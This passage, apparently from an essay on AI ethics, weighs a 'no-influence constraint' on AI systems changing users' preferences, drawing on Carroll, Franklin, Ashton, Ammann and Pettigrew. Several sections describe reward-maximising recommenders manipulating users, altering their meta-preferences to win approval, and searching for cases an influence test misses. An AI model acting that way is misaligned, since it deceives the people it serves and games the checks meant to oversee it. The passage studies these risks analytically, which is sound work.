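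The premise also isn't enough to justify a ban on all influence. If the system produced Bob's approval, that approval isn't evidence of whether the system treated him well or badly. Other evidence remains, such as what he asked for in advance and whether the system told him the truth.

### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

The personal trainer example is Carroll and colleagues' main evidence that no formal test is sufficient. Diana dislikes a nudge to exercise while she is tired but welcomes it once she is energised. Her ratings and transitions are the same as Bob's.

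Suppose it is right to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the ratings and the transitions has to treat them alike, so it is wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if a uniquely correct behaviour exists, the mathematical structure of the problem may not identify it. They don't insist that Diana should be nudged. Nudging her could be paternalistic, and she may have good reason to want some peace.

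A developer could write one rule for Bob and another for Diana, but a general-purpose system involves too many cases to write a rule for each. On social media, any choice of content may move a user toward or away from a hobby, a travel destination or a political party. The developer has to pick one objective in advance and hope that it works acceptably in every case.

One can reply that the two models are identical only because they leave out morally relevant facts, such as whether the person asked for the influence. If the developer adds a variable for this, a rule can distinguish Diana, who installed the trainer because she wanted to exercise more, from Bob, who never asked for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that in practice it would be very hard to represent everything morally relevant, and harder still to get people to express it in their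 ratings. They also think a learning method could easily end up with the same numbers for two such cases, especially if people's ratings are on different scales.

The reply is right in principle, but people still have to decide that an advance request matters, and what to do when a compulsive gambler requests reminders about betting offers. A richer description lets a formal rule apply a moral judgement that people have already made. Only a weaker form of the premise therefore holds, namely that no test based on ratings and transitions alone separates good influence from bad.

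The no-influence constraint is a test of this kind. It leaves both Bob and Diana alone, so if nudging Diana is right, the constraint gets her case wrong. Unidentifiability is no reason to prefer it to a rule that influences both. Anyone who prefers the constraint must do so because they believe that wrongly influencing Bob is worse than wrongly neglecting Diana.

### Where undisturbed preferences come from

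Franklin and colleagues propose a framework in which preferences depend on the environment in which people choose, what they are able to do, and what they have done before. Advertisers, employers and governments deliberately arrange much of that environment. When an AI system does nothing, all of these influences continue to shape a person's preferences, and the constraint treats the resulting preferences as the standard.

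Deprivation is one such influence. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which change to fit what is available without the person intending it. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that people who grow up with few options, especially women, often come to want little more than they have, so their contentment is a poor measure of whether they are treated justly.

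Suppose that 2% of the girls in a poor district would come to want a career in engineering if an AI careers assistant did nothing, and that 20% would if it told them about scholarships. The constraint requires the assistant to keep the figure at 2%, even though that figure reflects which careers the girls have heard of and which they think they can afford, rather than what they want when left to themselves.

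But adaptation isn't always a defect. A runner who loses the use of his legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball hasn't deceived himself, and an outsider who dismissed his new preference would insult him. Franklin and colleagues cite an account by the philosopher Ben Colburn that helps separate these cases. On this account, covertly changing someone's preferences violates their autonomy because they cannot correctly understand why they have the new ones. Manipulation and induced addiction fail this test, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character pass it. The fox also fails, because he thinks he dislikes the grapes for their taste. A developer who applied the test to the natural evolution of preferences would have to exclude part of it, and the constraint provides no way to do that.

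The problem is most serious when somebody else has already manipulated the user. Suppose a fraudster has persuaded a lonely man to send money to an imaginary fiancée. If his banking assistant does nothing, there is a 90% chance that he will still want to send it in six months. A frank conversation would lower this to 40%, but the constraint forbids it because the no-intervention baseline starts after the fraudster has persuaded him. In Bob's case, doing nothing restores his natural preferences, so the constraint would restore them too. Whether the constraint reverses earlier manipulation or preserves it therefore depends on whether the effects would fade on their own.

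Teaching and therapy aim to change people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A patient who is afraid of leaving her house wants therapy to change what she fears and avoids. If her fear would persist without the chatbot, the constraint requires the chatbot to leave it as it is.

If she would otherwise have seen a human therapist, the result reverses. Suppose the therapist would have had a 60% chance of curing her. A chatbot that takes the therapist's place must then have the same chance of curing her, since leaving her fear untouched would now count as influence. The constraint favours whatever would have happened without the chatbot, whether or not that would have changed the patient. This may be treatment for a patient who can afford it and continued fear for one who can't.

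### Preferences about one's own preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that comparisons with a baseline can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that the system has to learn what people think of their own preferences. They and their colleagues distinguish several kinds:

- **Meta-preference.** A preference about another preference. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure.
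- **Conative preference.** A wish about what one's preferences will be in future, such as the wish to like mushrooms. A person can have a guilty pleasure without any wish to lose it.
- **Preference-change preference.** A preference about how one's preferences form. Someone may be happy to become a vegetarian by reading about farming but not by watching advertisements.

Ashton and Franklin define manipulation partly as deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission in a way that reduces their autonomy. They don't think manipulation has to be hidden, since people can know how a slot machine works on them and still be manipulated by it.

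They propose asking users for consent. If the system can predict how an item would change a user, it can tell her before showing it and let her decline. Film classification does something similar, although it describes a film's content, not its effect on the viewer. The system could also show her examples of what it predicts she likes, so that if she watched two musicals from the 1970s, she can explain that they were an exception and not a new taste.

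This requires forecasting how each item would change each user, which is as hard as making the forecasts the constraint needs. It also requires people's views about changes that many of them have never considered, and the system can influence their answers by how it describes a change and by when and how often it asks. Another weakness, which Ashton and Franklin admit, is that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her full approval. They don't know how easy this would be. Citing Pettigrew, they maintain that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, while a chronic illness can change both.

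Adding a further level doesn't remove the weakness, because people can have preferences about their meta-preferences too. Carroll and colleagues mention the economist David George's (2001) answer that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, so a person's meta-preferences can still serve as a standard. This works only if the two don't change together, and a system that maximises approval would have an incentive to change both.

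Carroll and colleagues' model lets people express such wishes only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that people can rate a change from one preference state to another. But adding these ratings to the total wouldn't reliably protect natural Bob, because a large enough gain could outweigh his objection to being changed, just as it can outweigh a penalty. His objection protects him only if the developer makes it a condition the system must meet before changing him.

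Such a condition can also be too strict. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Diana vaguely wishes she liked exercise but badly wants to stay on the couch, respecting her meta-preference could mean badgering her to exercise every evening.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In the series of posts *The Value Change Problem*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges a change's legitimacy by how it came about, not by whether the new values are better, which avoids having to choose either the old values or the new ones as the standard.

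Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts, and could stop whenever he liked. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. A recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz until Finley becomes obsessed with it. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, although both end up with the same taste. Ammann attributes the difference to how much each person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the recommender served a company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

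The no-influence constraint leads to different conclusions. It forbids an assistant's listening suggestions if Daniel would have given up without them. If Elsa would have joined the cult anyway, the constraint requires her assistant to leave her just as likely to end up loving jazz. It matches Ammann's view in one respect, because it forbids a system from holding back a change that would otherwise have happened.

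To apply Ammann's account, a developer has to know how a change happened and whether the person was really able to stop it. The developer can learn little about either from click records. A system could also technically satisfy the account by leaving people free to leave at any point while making sure that nobody wants to. Finley, for example, can close the app at any time but may no longer want to.

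People don't always want the ability to change course, either. Alice deliberately gave up some of it when she asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Economists have long studied people who recruit others to enforce rules on them in this way. If the assistant always lets her change her mind, it can't serve her purpose, but if it never does, she is stuck with her earlier choice. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point that still needs testing on harder cases, such as parenting and education.

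### Weighing earlier and later selves

Philosophers have also approached the problem as a conflict between a person's past, present and future selves. Carroll and colleagues summarise two theories that Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Under the present-aim theory, it is rational for people to act on their current aims, without giving special weight to later ones. Under the self-interest theory, people should do what will be best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want now. Parfit doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from no particular time, because whoever evaluates it does so at some moment, with the aims they have then.

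Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes taking a weighted average of the different selves' values. In Bob's case, the result depends heavily on the weights. Let w be natural Bob's weight and 1 − w influenced Bob's. At each step, doing nothing is worth 10w − 100(1 − w) and showing a conspiracy theory is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). Doing nothing is better only if w is more than 20/31, or about 65%. Diana's numbers are the same, so the trainer should leave her alone only if her tired self has more than about 65% of the weight. A developer who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana has to weight their selves differently, and the numbers don't justify doing so.

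This approach therefore needs weights for the selves and ratings on a scale they all share. It also has to stop the system from affecting the weights. Suppose each self counts in proportion to how long it exists, which amounts to using real-time reward again. If the system always shows conspiracy theories over ten steps, influenced Bob exists for nine of them, so natural Bob's weight falls to 10%. The average is then 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 100 = 80 per step, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

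Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's proposal significant progress but raise two difficulties. If people revise the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could produce plans that contradict each other. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the ratings, since natural Bob's horror of conspiracy theories may already include his view of how much a future, happily deluded Bob should count.

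### A cautious default

All these alternatives require somebody to judge which changes are acceptable, and often that will be the company that profits from them. The best defence of the constraint is that it rules out that judgement. A company under the constraint has to show that its users want what they would have wanted without its product, so it can't argue that they are better off hooked on it.

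The case for caution is stronger when an AI system has many users. A misguided teacher affects a few hundred pupils, and other teachers may correct the damage. If a system with a hundred million users makes the same mistake, it can affect all of them, and few people may be left who still hold the old preference and could object.

However, an imperfect test can still be better than a ban. Suppose that 90% of a system's opportunities for influence would help people, by 1 point each, and 10% would harm them, by 20 points each. Allowing all of it gives an average of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 points per opportunity, so a ban, which gives 0, is better. But a test that blocks 80% of the harmful influence and only 20% of the helpful influence gives 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32. People rely on imperfect tests like this when they advise friends or raise children. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about AI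 because people generally manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of what they owe to someone who changes over time.

But a system that maximises reward may search for the cases that the test misses. If it finds enough to get 40% of the harmful influence through instead of 20%, the average falls to 0.72 − 0.8 = −0.08, and the ban is better again. The case for the constraint is therefore strongest for systems that have both the ability and the incentive to exploit a looser rule. It is weaker for a tutoring program whose developer earns nothing from what the pupils come to want.

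Critics can still object that the constraint favours the status quo. Its defenders can answer that people go on changing through friendship, argument, schooling and experience, and that a campaigner can still persuade them that the way they live is wrong. The constraint only denies the system the authority to replace this natural course. It doesn't imply that the course is good, much as a rule against judges taking part in election campaigns implies nothing about whether the current government deserves to win.

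This answer works as long as other people can do the persuading. It doesn't help the man with the imaginary fiancée if only the banking assistant knows about the payments. A developer could make the constraint a default and allow exceptions, for instance when a user has asked for the change in advance or when there is strong evidence of fraud. Most people would probably welcome both exceptions. But someone must then decide whether a request was made freely and what counts as fraud, and a company that wants more influence over its users will have a reason to interpret both generously.
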